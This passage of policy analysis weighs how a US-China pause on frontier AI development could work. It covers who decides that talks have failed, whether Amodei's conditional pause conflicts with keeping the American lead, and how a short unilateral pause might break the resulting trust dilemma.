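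Somebody would also have to decide when the talks had failed. Companies eager to resume would find it easy to conclude that China was determined to race, so the negotiators should say in advance what would count as failure, such as China refusing inspections while training a much larger model. Until there is clear evidence, people will disagree about who has to prove their case. Mowshowitz (*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, 2026) thinks that anyone building something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to.

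The two plans also offer China different terms. Plan A lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, while Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. If Salib is right, Amodei may have to choose between keeping the lead and getting the Chinese pause that he thinks an American pause should depend on.

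If China also adopted Amodei's rule and paused only if the United States did, the two countries would be in a trust dilemma. The United States could try to end it by pausing first for a few weeks, and could still resume before China caught up.
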